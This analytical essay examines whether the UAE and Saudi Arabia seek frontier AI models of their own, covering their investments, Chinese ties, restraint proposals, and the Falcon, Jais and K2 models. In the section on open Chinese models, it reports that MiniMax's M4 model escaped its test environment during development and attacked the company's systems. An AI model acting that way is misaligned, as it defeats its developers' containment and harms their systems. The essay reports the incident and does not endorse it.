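Comparing how the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Al Swaha, promotes the kingdom to different audiences is a partial test of its ambitions. In Silicon Valley he offered AI companies computing capacity, capital and customers, according to Gulf News' *Compute, capital, customers* (2026). In Hong Kong he again promoted digital infrastructure, but presented the kingdom as a bridge between Asian technology and world markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Can Become Global AI Hub Connecting East and West* (2026). He made the offer to host in both places but favoured a different partner in each, so the ambition to host is probably sincere, and exclusive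 loyalty to America is less certain. In Riyadh he also listed advanced Arabic models among the kingdom's achievements, according to Zawya's *Value of Saudi digital economy reaches $140bln* (2026).

People who hold this view can reply that the spending is consistent with the speeches. Otaiba's largest figure, $1.4 trillion for the United States over ten years, is of little use here because it covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI, and comes to $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. Narrower commitments are more informative, though many are not firm. For example, the terms on which Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund may finance Humain are non-binding, according to Verdict's *Infra backs HUMAIN with $1.2bn deal for Saudi AI infrastructure expansion* (2026). Humain is also seeking money for a domestic data-centre fund, according to EnterpriseAM's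 *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

| State | Commitment | Activity | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | MGX's first fund | Investing | $49 billion | Raised, partly from foreign investors |
| UAE | Aligned Data Centres, bought with partners | Investing | About $40 billion | Completed |
| Saudi Arabia | Stake in xAI | Investing | $3 billion | Paid |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's venture capital fund | Investing | $10 billion | Announced in 2025 (EnterpriseAM) |
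| Saudi Arabia | Humain's agreements with American technology companies | Mostly hosting | $23 billion | Signed by mid-2025 (EnterpriseAM) |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's data-centre fund | Hosting | $2.5 billion at first | Sought, awaiting approval (EnterpriseAM) |
| Saudi Arabia | National Infrastructure Fund's support for Humain | Hosting | Up to $1.2 billion | Non-binding (Verdict) |

The amounts should not be added together, because some of the money may be counted twice. Neither TII nor Humain seems to publish what it spends on training, so the comparison here relies on a rough estimate. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about 4.4 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $13 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. A run a hundred times larger would cost about $1.3 billion and might still fall short of the frontier in 2026. Salaries, data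 and failed experiments would add a great deal to both figures.

Training a modest national model costs so much less than building a data centre that hosting would dominate the budget even of a government that valued the two equally. Outside investors widen the gap, because they will pay for buildings that earn rent but have little reason to pay for a national model. Buying American chips and shares also pleases Washington, as the speeches do, so the spending is not fully independent evidence. A state can also train models on some of the chips it buys for hosting.

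The comparison is more useful for frontier models. The $3 billion that Saudi Arabia put into xAI would have covered two of the $1.3 billion runs, and MGX's fund would have covered more than thirty. Either state could therefore have paid for at least one serious attempt. If neither has made one, the reason is probably a shortage of researchers or permitted chips, the cost of keeping up year after year, or a preference for investing in other companies' models, rather than the price of a single run. Only that preference would support the premise that they don't want a frontier model of their own.

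## The view that they want frontier models of their own

The opposite view is that both states want frontier models of their own but have so far lacked the means to build them. ADNOC's contract with OpenAI is compatible with this view, but each such purchase gives the supplier, and the government that regulates it, more power over the buyer. If AI later runs ministries, ports and air defences, whoever can withdraw it will have power over the country. Two states with large funds might reasonably pay a great deal to avoid that.

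Officials in both countries often say they want "sovereign AI". This rarely shows whether they want frontier models of their own, because they use the phrase for at least three things, only one of which requires a state to develop a model itself.

### Three things called sovereign AI

The least demanding form of sovereign AI is local control of data, with a foreign company still supplying the model. In Gulf News' *Pioneering AI*, Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud company Core42, describes its "sovereign-enabled cloud", which lets ministries use advanced AI while controlling where their data is stored and who can see it. Eric Leandri, head of the Emirati company Aleria, thinks the UAE needs sovereign AI for only about 30% of what it does but considers that part the most critical, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026).

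A state can also adapt a published, or open, model and run it on machines at home, where the developer cannot withdraw it. The most demanding option is for a national institution to train a model from scratch, which is what MBZUAI means when it calls K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from January 2026, "fully sovereign". MBZUAI (2026) says its own institute curated all the training data.

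Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. They represent a state's control over its models as

M = min(1, 1 − e⁻ᵃˣ + θDC),

where x is spending on models, a is how productive that spending is, D and C are the state's control over data and computing on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is how strongly the two reinforce each other. On this assumption, building data centres helps a state towards models of its own, so heavy spending on hosting could be a step towards development. However, C should presumably be low where foreign tenants run the chips under American licences, and the last term then adds little. Singh and Sengupta also infer that both Gulf states value sovereignty highly from their spending on Arabic models and sovereign clouds, so the exercise is not separate evidence of what they want.

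Suppliers of "sovereign" systems, such as Leandri, have an interest in keeping the phrase vague. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that companies now get to define sovereignty on their own terms by selling "sovereign" data centres, clouds and models.

### Losing access

The fear of losing access became much more concrete in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026), the order applied to them "whether inside or outside the United States". The government had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty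 calls* describes the order as the first export-control directive against an AI company. Gulf News' *The real AI risk for UAE firms may be losing access* points out that the order was based on nationality rather than location, and that it covered many of the people who build the UAE's AI.

Keeping data at home would not have helped, because an American company would still have had to switch the model off. An adapted open model would have kept running. The episode is therefore a good argument for holding a copy of a model's parameters, but it supports training a model from scratch only if one also expects the best open models to disappear or fall far behind.

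Ministers in the two governments seem to disagree about whether a few models will dominate the AI market. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* reports that in January 2026 Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, predicted a consolidated market with "a few predominant models in the world". The same month, the Saudi investment minister, Khalid Al-Falih, told the Davos forum that AI would soon become a commodity that no single company or country monopolised, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AI race is on* (2026). A state that loses one supplier can turn to another if Al-Falih is right, but if the market consolidates as Al Olama predicts, it may have to own one of the few models or depend on someone who does.

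Surveillance and price are weaker reasons to train from scratch. Computer Weekly cites a warning from the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, that US authorities can demand data stored in Britain by American cloud companies, because those companies are bound by American law. The same would presumably apply to data stored in Riyadh, but using an open model on Saudi-run machines would avoid the problem. A domestic model need only be decent to limit what OpenAI can charge, because customers could switch to it for most tasks.

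A state with its own model would still need American chips, and the rule that lets G42 and Core42 buy them without a licence expires on 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Owning the model can still make sense, because a state cut off from new chips cannot add computing capacity but can normally keep running the machines it has, whereas a supplier that withdraws a model can stop the service the same day.

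A Gulf state that fears dependence would also find a restraint agreement harder to accept. Under the MIRI draft, American companies could keep running the models they had already trained, while nobody else could train an equal one. The state would therefore remain dependent for as long as the agreement lasted. Limits on publishing dangerous models, like those in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would also leave it with fewer open models to use instead.

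### Arabic, law and prestige

Tareq Amin of Humain says that Arabic is "significantly underrepresented at the frontier" of AI. In Khaleej Times' *Sovereign AI emerges as next battleground for Gulf economies* (2026), Andrew Chen of Magna AI, a Riyadh company that sells Arabic systems, distinguishes a model that can communicate in Arabic from one designed for the region's language, culture and ways of working. There are also political and religious reasons to want a national model. Yew and colleagues describe how a GPT-4 answer spurred Korean work on national models by presenting the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed, contrary to South Korea's position. The Saudi government could object in the same way to a foreign model's answers about the monarchy or inheritance under Islamic law.

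Humain's work suggests that adaptation can deal with much of this. In September 2026 it released a preview of humain-m3, which it commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax. MiniMax took one of its existing models, with 428 billion parameters, and trained it further on more than one trillion tokens of Arabic. Humain (2026) reports that the model had the highest average score of the frontier models tested on seven Arabic benchmarks. It is harder to test whether the values in the original training data still affect the model's answers. Humain also planned to publish the parameters under MiniMax's licence, so the foreign developer would still set the terms of use.

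Even this project might have been illegal under the MIRI draft. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the rule of thumb for training FLOP counts only those. If it uses more than about 17 billion, training it on a trillion tokens would exceed the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. The agreement could therefore restrict a government that only wanted a model that was good at Arabic.

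Both countries want prestige, but it is less clear that they need a frontier model to get it. Saudi Arabia's 2020 AI strategy aimed for global leadership and a place in the world's top 15. By early 2025 the kingdom ranked 14th in one index, and first for its government's strategy, according to Middle East AI News' *AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals* (2025). *Saudi Arabia's Intelligent Era* (2025), an article from the kingdom's communications ministry, MCIT, says the country "continues to cement its position as a global leader" in AI. In January, Al Olama boasted of building something "no one has the audacity to dream of", referring to the Abu Dhabi data-centre campus.

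### What officials say they will build

Saudi Arabia's boldest statement came at the LEAP technology conference in early 2025, when Mohammed Alotaibi, acting head of the state's research authority, presented three "moonshot" goals. The last was to develop aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and "aligned" means that it pursues the aims its makers intend. Middle East AI News describes the goal as a national AGI, which implies that Saudi Arabia would train the system rather than buy it. But Alotaibi presented the goal alongside smart cities and a quantum computer, as a framework for research, and announced no computing cluster or budget for it. The deadline is also 25 years away, so it commits current officials to little.

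Al Olama's remarks in January are closer to current policy. He said the UAE trains models from scratch, "kept exporting" them to countries that cannot build their own, and wanted to offer those countries "sovereign options" that they could train further. In *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech 'bridge'*, Hussain likewise treats exporting language models to markets that ChatGPT serves poorly as one of two pillars of Emirati strategy, alongside investment in American companies. A supplier to such markets needs cheap, adaptable models, which may be well behind the frontier.

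In May 2026 Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, called the UAE "effectively the third country in the world capable of producing frontier AI models" and said that in five or ten years it should have companies comparable to Meta or OpenAI, according to The National's *From digital twins to frontier language models* (2026). He calls a model sovereign when Emirati institutions produce it, but in the same interview he names keeping data in the country as a main advantage. Xing runs the university that makes the models, so he has reason to rate their standing and prospects generously.

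Faisal Al Bannai is probably a better guide to policy. He advises the UAE's president and is secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the government body that oversees TII. On 6 October 2026 he said that TII had first competed at the frontier of large language models and had then focused more on smaller, specialised ones, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). He estimated that 70–80% of companies' needs do not require an extremely large model. This shift is the clearest retreat from the frontier by either state. He presents it as a judgement about usefulness, though a laboratory that could no longer keep up might well give the same explanation.

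Al Bannai still worries about dependence. He said in the same conversation that a country that cannot control a model's weights is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". His answer is to use the best closed models from abroad and build open ones at home. For him, sovereignty means being able to test, modify and develop the technology, and a well-understood open model could allow this just as well as one trained from scratch. So a government can sincerely fear being cut off without wanting a frontier model of its own.

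### Humain and its partners

Since mid-2026, Saudi Arabia's closest thing to a plan for developing frontier models has been Humain's agreement with Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral (2026) announced on 24 August that the two would develop and localise advanced models, starting with cybersecurity and voice, and that they "plan to develop frontier models that perform strongly in Arabic". It valued the whole collaboration, which also covers infrastructure and sales, in the hundreds of millions of euros. It gave no date for a model and said only that it would "explore" using Humain's data centres.

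Mistral defines sovereign AI as keeping data, computing and operations under the customer's control, with models that the customer can adapt and own "on open weights". This definition mostly fits the second meaning. Mistral would supply much of the skill, and the money would probably not cover even one training run at the $1.3 billion estimated earlier. The arrangement is also not exclusive to Saudi Arabia, since Mistral signed a partnership with G42 in May 2025, according to Middle East AI News.

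Cohere, a Canadian developer, has a firmer commitment from Humain. In July 2026 the two companies announced at least 50 megawatts of dedicated computing, which they expect to be running by the last quarter of 2027. Assuming about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, that would power roughly 35,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three months. The cluster is therefore large enough for a serious attempt at a frontier model, but it is for Cohere's own next models. The agreement separately covers "sovereign" models, including Arabic and specialised ones, but gives no size or date for them.

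According to Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, Amin promised in November that "the world's largest open-weight model", with 3 trillion parameters, would be available in the kingdom by 15 December. He also called Humain "completely independent, resilient and sovereign". He credited Saudis with the software, the cloud service and the running of the infrastructure, but did not say who had trained the model. He said Humain was "bringing" it, which sounds more like deployment than development.

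| Statement | Meaning of sovereign AI | Budget | Cluster | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi AGI goal, 2025 | From scratch, by implication | None given | None given | 2050 |
| Al Olama on exports, January 2026 | From scratch for the UAE, adapted for its customers | None given | None given | None given |
| Xing on Emirati rivals to OpenAI, May 2026 | From scratch; also local data | None given | None given | 2031–2036 |
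| Humain and Cohere, July 2026 | Arabic and specialised models, method open | None given | 50 MW, for Cohere | Late 2027, for the cluster |
| Humain and Mistral, August 2026 | Mostly adapted open models | Hundreds of millions of euros, for everything | Under discussion | None given |
| Al Bannai, October 2026 | Control of weights, adapted or from scratch | None given | None given | None given |
| Humain's 3-trillion-parameter model, November 2026 | Open model run locally, developer unnamed | None given | Local, size not given | 15 December 2026 |

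None of these statements combines a budget, a cluster and a date for a frontier model that either state would train itself. This is only moderate evidence that no such plan exists, because a government might keep one quiet to avoid alarming Washington. But both states usually announce AI projects early and with a lot of publicity, and a very large cluster reserved for domestic training would be hard to hide from its American suppliers.

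### Learning on small models

People who think the ambition is real can reply that every laboratory starts small. Researchers test data and methods on small models, measure how performance improves with size, and use the trend to plan an expensive training run. OpenAI's largest language model had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 and 175 billion a year later, so the size of its 2019 model was a poor guide to its ambitions.

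MBZUAI's releases fit this pattern fairly well. The university released K2 Think in September 2025, a new base model in December, and K2 Think V2 in January 2026. In September 2026 it released K2 Horizon, six models from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters that largely share one architecture and training method, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). A team that can make one method work across that range has learned much of what it needs for a larger training run.

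The growth is less steep than the parameter counts suggest. The largest K2 Horizon model uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters for each token. If K2 Think V2 uses all 70 billion of its parameters, as ordinary models do, the K2 Horizon model needs about a third as much computation per token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is twice MIRI's ceiling but a fiftieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The smaller models can be used on watches and phones, so they need not be steps towards a larger one. OpenAI's jump in 2020 came with a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft and a supercomputer built for the purpose, and MBZUAI has announced nothing comparable.

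The reply works less well for Saudi Arabia. A laboratory learns to train large models mainly by training them, but MiniMax trained humain-m3. Humain's engineers would have to learn by working on the company's ALLaM models or alongside Mistral and Cohere.

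## The view that they are keeping their options open

Both of the previous views assume that the two governments have a settled aim. The governments may instead be putting off two choices for as long as they can: whether to host other companies' AI or develop their own, and whether to depend on Washington or Beijing. A government that thinks this way could build data centres for American tenants, fund modest laboratories at home and keep its Chinese partners without seeing any inconsistency.

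Under a restraint agreement, such a government would lose the chance to build a frontier model later, even if it does not want one now. An agreement that included both superpowers would also make it harder to play one off against the other. If American and Chinese inspectors had to approve large training runs jointly, as in the MIRI draft, neither Gulf state could get from one superpower what the other had refused.

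### Room for manoeuvre

Bilal Baloch defends this policy in an essay for the Atlantic Council (2026), an American foreign-policy institute. He argues that a government with legal authority over a model's owner also has authority over the model, wherever it runs. Washington used that power over Anthropic in June, and Beijing has an equivalent, since Chinese developers must register their models with the state before release. Baloch compares the Gulf states to India under Jawaharlal Nehru, who refused to join either side in the Cold War and whose critics called this equivocation. In his view, dealing with both American AI companies and Chinese hardware suppliers gives the Gulf "room for maneuver".

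Jacob Helberg, the architect of the American AI supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, said the brief curbs on Anthropic's models were designed to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026). A foreign buyer who accepts that explanation could still want a second supplier.

Baloch's main evidence is that Gulf sovereign funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, including $12.9 billion from Mubadala. But he concedes that the chips and frontier models this money buys still come from the two countries the Gulf wants to depend on less. His comparison with India is also imperfect, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia rely on American military protection. Baloch is a partner at an Abu Dhabi venture capital fund, so he may be inclined to see a strategy in purchases that others would attribute to wealthy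 buyers dealing with every supplier.

A less flattering version of the argument is that both states are backing whoever seems likely to lead in AI. On this view, they chose American partners because American chips and models were the best, not because they shared American values, and they would reconsider if the United States lost its lead.

Hedging has a cost, because Washington may trust a hedger less. Suppose that in any year there is a chance *p* that the United States cuts off a state's AI supplies, costing it *L* if it has no fallback and a smaller amount *F* if it has one. The fallback costs *k* a year and raises the chance of a cut-off by *q*. It is worth having if

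p(L − F) > k + qF.

If *p* is 5%, *L* is 100 and *F* is 60, the fallback saves an average of 2 a year. If having it raises the chance of a cut-off by one percentage point, the saving falls to 1.4. If it raises the chance by four points, the state is worse off with the fallback, even if it costs nothing. A state that hedges sensibly would therefore choose fallbacks that Washington tolerates, and both states' links with China fit this fairly well.

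### What G42 sold

Malay Mail (2023) reported that by early 2023 G42 had bought a stake worth more than $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, through its 42XFund. Later that year G42 reached a secret agreement with the Biden administration to turn away from China. In February 2024 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Bloomberg (2024) that all its earlier Chinese investments were "already divested". Mike Gallagher, who chaired the US House committee on China and had urged the Commerce Department to consider action against G42, welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). G42 also removed Huawei chips from its AI data centres, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42.

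In July, however, Bloomberg (2024) reported that another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, had taken over the management of 42XFund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the Chinese retailer JD.com. The report relied on unnamed sources. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both firms, so Xiao's statement could be true of G42 while the shares remained under his oversight. Nobody outside the talks seems to know exactly what G42 had promised to do with the shares, so it is hard to say whether the transfer broke the agreement. The motive may have been purely financial, since selling unlisted shares in a hurry usually means accepting a low price. But a government keeping its options open would also have wanted to satisfy Washington without giving up the assets.

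The rest of the Emirati state appears to have made no such promise. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Mubadala still invest in China, as EnterpriseAM reported in October 2026. The telecoms company e& works with both Huawei and Microsoft, although it no longer owns part of Khazna. MGX acquired 15% of TikTok's American business in January 2026, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats on the Trump family's dealings with the UAE. The purchase is hardly a hedge, since the sale was meant to reduce ByteDance's control of an American service.

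### Saudi Arabia's Chinese partners

Saudi Arabia has made no comparable break with China, and its links with Chinese companies grew in 2026. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, reports that in September ByteDance's cloud company, BytePlus, and the Saudi telecoms company Mobily announced a cloud region in Riyadh, with a joint investment of more than $150 million. A cloud region is a group of data centres from which a company rents out computing.

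| State | Chinese link | Date and latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com | Under Lunate's management in July 2024 | Bloomberg |
| UAE | Huawei chips in G42's AI data centres | Removed after talks with the Biden administration | Phenomenal World |
| UAE | Abu Dhabi funds' investments in China | Continuing in October 2026 | EnterpriseAM |
| Saudi Arabia | Huawei's cloud service | Operating since September 2023 | EnterpriseAM |
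| Saudi Arabia | DeepSeek models in Aramco's Dammam data centres | In place by June 2026 | Phenomenal World |
| Saudi Arabia | $2 billion server-making venture between Lenovo and Alat, a PIF company | In place by June 2026 | Phenomenal World |
| Saudi Arabia | Tencent's cloud region | A large freight platform agreed to move there in August 2026 | Xinhua |
| Saudi Arabia | BytePlus and Mobily's cloud region | Announced in September 2026 | Xinhua |

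Saudi state money has also gone into Chinese AI companies. Prosperity7, an Aramco venture fund, took a minority stake in Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, in a 2024 funding round, though it is unclear whether it still holds the stake. In the largest recent deal, PIF's Savvy Games Group agreed in March 2026 to buy the games company Moonton from ByteDance for a reported sum above $6 billion, according to Skadden's *ByteDance to Sell Moonton Holdings* (2026). This is twice what the kingdom paid for its stake in xAI, but it gives the kingdom no share in ByteDance's models.

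Much of this is ordinary trade. Leber (2025), in *Imports and Influence*, attributes China's growing economic weight in the Gulf to its manufacturing capacity and the wider range of advanced technology it now offers. Warner (2026), in *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia*, mentions robotaxis and factories as well as AI, and countries don't buy robotaxis to hedge against the United States. The cloud regions are better evidence of hedging, because a company that lost access to an American cloud could move some of its work there. But they may be small. At Alexander's cost of $10–20 billion per gigawatt, $150 million would pay for about 8 to 15 megawatts, or at most 0.5% of Humain's target for 2030.

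### Why open Chinese models matter

A Gulf laboratory can download a strong open Chinese model to build on without a US licence, and neither Washington nor Beijing can later withdraw it. In almost every month of 2026, the leading Chinese open model was larger than any that an American laboratory released, according to a report by the model-sharing company Hugging Face cited in Global Times' *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) points out that this is awkward for a US strategy built on controlling chips.

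These models are still well short of the frontier. On 3 December 2026 MiniMax unveiled M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. According to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), the company claims that M4 matches the best Chinese and open models on most tasks but admits that it lags well behind the best models outside China. The admission is probably reliable, since a company has little reason to understate its own product. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expects American models to extend their lead in 2027, though he calculates that M4's output costs 69% less than that of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

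MiniMax hopes to publish M4's weights within weeks. At four bits per parameter, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes and just fit in the memory of five Nvidia GB300 chips. The United States has cleared Humain and G42 to buy up to 35,000 of these chips each. Training M4 on another trillion tokens of Arabic would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 28 hours on 10,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier. Either state could therefore manage this fallback easily, although the extra training would use four times the MIRI draft's limit.

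The fallback depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models, and on Beijing allowing it. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that the two developers received clearance to take their models abroad in October. Beijing could refuse clearance for later models, and the Gulf's copies would then gradually become outdated. Safety concerns could also limit what companies publish. During development, MiniMax's M4 model found serious software vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and attacked the company's systems. MiniMax reduced the public version's cybersecurity skills and will offer a separate edition only to approved research institutions.

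M4 also runs on Chinese chips, so a Gulf state could in principle run a capable model without any American technology. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* reports MiniMax's claim that one Huawei chip produces 1,589 tokens per second, about as many as smaller models achieve on a GB300. These are MiniMax's own measurements, they compare different models, and they cover only inference. The high-speed memory these chips need is scarce in China, so Huawei may have few to export, and installing them could endanger a state's American licences.

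### Allegations about technology reaching China

The best-known allegation against G42 is that it gave Huawei technology which helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US agencies had received intelligence to this effect in 2022, according to Middle East Eye. G42 denied it, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington institute, describes the technology as flight software. If the transfer happened, it took place before G42's agreement with the Biden administration.

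American chips in the UAE and Saudi Arabia could benefit China if smugglers ship them on or if Chinese companies rent time on them there. Researchers suspect that some smuggled chips have passed through both states, but smuggling through a trading hub does not show that its government approves. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities against illicit buyers, so it evidently considers the country both a risk and a partner in enforcement.

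Renting would be harder to detect than smuggling, because an inspector who counted the chips would find them all in place. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that critics of the new American chip rule fear G42's machines could be used this way, though their fear is not evidence that this has happened. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have further restricted Chinese organisations' remote access to advanced computing, according to 72news.ru's *Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров* (2026).

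A former senior US official told Middle East Eye that he did not expect the UAE to be loyal to the United States and that the Saudis "might be a little better". In AI, the two states' public records since 2024 suggest the opposite.

### The turn towards Washington

The UAE has made a real sacrifice for American technology. G42 gave up Huawei's chips, but only a first batch of the American chips that Washington later approved had arrived before July 2026, according to Just Security. A government with a good Chinese alternative might have used it during the wait, but Huawei probably had nothing comparable to sell. i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026) describes the UAE as wanting to build AI infrastructure, not to compete with the United States on the most advanced models or chips.

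Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is gaining autonomy by making itself part of America's global computing network, with help from open models, cheap energy and its own capital. If he is right, a state could commit fully to American suppliers and still keep its options open for later.

Saudi Arabia also uses American hardware. Humain's systems run on Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm chips, and the company announced a collaboration with Microsoft shortly before it released humain-m3, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the kingdom as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major American partnerships. Humain hedges mainly in its choice of models, where a Chinese supplier costs little and has not so far led to the loss of its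 American chips.

### How to tell hedging from alignment

Buying from both sides does not by itself show hedging, since a customer who only wanted the best price would do the same. A country that is hedging should keep buying from both even when that means giving up a better deal.

Abu Dhabi may soon face such a choice. G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free access to chips in April 2027 unless they become American companies or obtain a new approval. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring. A hedger would do that because a sale would be hard to reverse, but a government that hoped to turn G42 into a frontier developer would do the same. Selling control would be more informative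 because it would count against both explanations.

Saudi Arabia has more reason than the UAE to hedge, because its access depends on a licence that Washington can revoke and that Park says "may be ephemeral". The kingdom's behaviour would be easier to interpret if its access were as secure as the UAE's. If Humain were aligned, it would then probably base its next Arabic model on an American or French one, even if a Chinese model were slightly better. If it were hedging, it would keep a Chinese supplier even if that supplier were slightly worse. If it only wanted value, it would choose whichever was best.

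A state that wanted to keep the option of developing a frontier model would also pay for things that hosting does not require, such as a permanent training team and chips that no customer has booked. The UAE funds permanent training teams at MBZUAI and TII. Saudi Arabia's Humain plans to find customers before it builds, which would leave few chips unbooked, and it commissioned its largest Arabic model from MiniMax. Saudi Arabia therefore seems to be preserving its choice of suppliers more than its ability to become a developer.

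## How far the Gulf's own models are from the frontier

The UAE's main families of language models are Falcon, Jais and K2. Saudi Arabia has ALLaM and the model that Humain commissioned from MiniMax. All of these are behind the best American systems. Emirati laboratories now train models from scratch, and their largest known run used about an eightieth of the computation estimated for xAI's Grok 4, while Saudi institutions have mostly taken models trained by foreign companies and adapted them to Arabic.

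### Falcon

TII trained its Falcon models from scratch. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes the generation that made the laboratory well known. TII trained the largest, Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens, most of them from the web. It rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips from Amazon's cloud, so it did not need a large cluster of its own. The training run used about a fifth of the computation that outside analysts estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of that year. No Gulf laboratory seems to have come as close to the frontier since, at least by this measure.

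The next generation's model, described in the *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as its predecessor. TII published it under a permissive licence based on the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, with an added acceptable-use policy. A later generation, Falcon-H1, runs two methods of processing text side by side in each layer. Its largest version has 34 billion parameters and its smallest has 521 million. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) used the smallest because it could test on a single chip the effect of removing each component of each layer. TII had therefore turned to smaller models about two years before Faisal Al Bannai spoke publicly about the change in October 2026.

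### Jais

Inception (a G42 subsidiary), MBZUAI and the American chipmaker Cerebras develop Jais, a family of models that specialise in Arabic. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) introduced the family. The technical report *Jais 2* (2026) describes two newer models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which the team trained from scratch and published under a licence that allows commercial use. The team believes the larger one is the biggest open Arabic-centred model trained from scratch.

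The training text came to about 2.2 trillion tokens, of which 624 billion were Arabic. The Arabic text includes poetry, literature, scientific writing, 26 billion tokens of religious texts and a small amount of writing in 17 dialects. To choose the mixture, the team ran 56 studies on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, then retested the best mixtures at 6.7 billion. It tuned settings such as the learning rate on a 100-million-parameter model and scaled them up. Frontier laboratories use the same approach before an expensive run, so the team has practised some of the right methods, though at a small scale.

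The experiments also show why there is little reason to build an enormous Arabic model. In smaller trials, about twice as much English as Arabic worked best, because a model carries over some of what it learns from one language to the other. The team then raised the Arabic share to 28% to use all the Arabic text it had. At that share, 624 billion Arabic tokens are enough for a training run of only 2.2 trillion tokens. In a run of 15 trillion, they would make up about 4% of the total, unless the developers repeated them or generated synthetic Arabic text. A government that mainly wanted good Arabic could therefore get most of the benefit of a frontier-sized run from a smaller one, or from training someone else's model further.

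Jais 2 ran on Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, two supercomputers in California that Cerebras built with G42. Each has 64 of Cerebras's very large chips, which are an alternative to Nvidia's. The UAE's national Arabic model is thus partly an American product, and the US government could have stopped the work without blocking any chip exports. The Jais 2 report claims the best results among the open models it tested on two Arabic leaderboards, but that comparison excludes the closed systems that ADNOC and the UAE government buy.

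### K2 and K2 Think

The K2 models, from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), are the UAE's most serious work on general-purpose models. IFM dates from May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The first K2 model was a base model with 65 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens. The claims made for the next one, K2 Think, did not hold up well.

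In September 2025 MBZUAI (2025) announced K2 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, and said it outperformed leading reasoning models 20 times its size. Cheng, Fan and colleagues also claimed "frontier performance" in *K2-Think*. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed the results, saying that some of the test problems were in the training data and that the evaluation had compared K2 Think with its rivals on unequal terms. K2 Think also depended on another company's work, since MBZUAI had built it on Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Storyboard18's *MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a low-cost reasoning model* (2025).

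IFM replaced the Chinese base within months. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a new base model with 70 billion parameters. IFM trained it from scratch on 12.25 trillion tokens, then on another 2.7 trillion chosen to improve reasoning and the handling of long documents. K2 Think V2, the "fully sovereign" model that MBZUAI released with G42 and Cerebras, builds on this base model.

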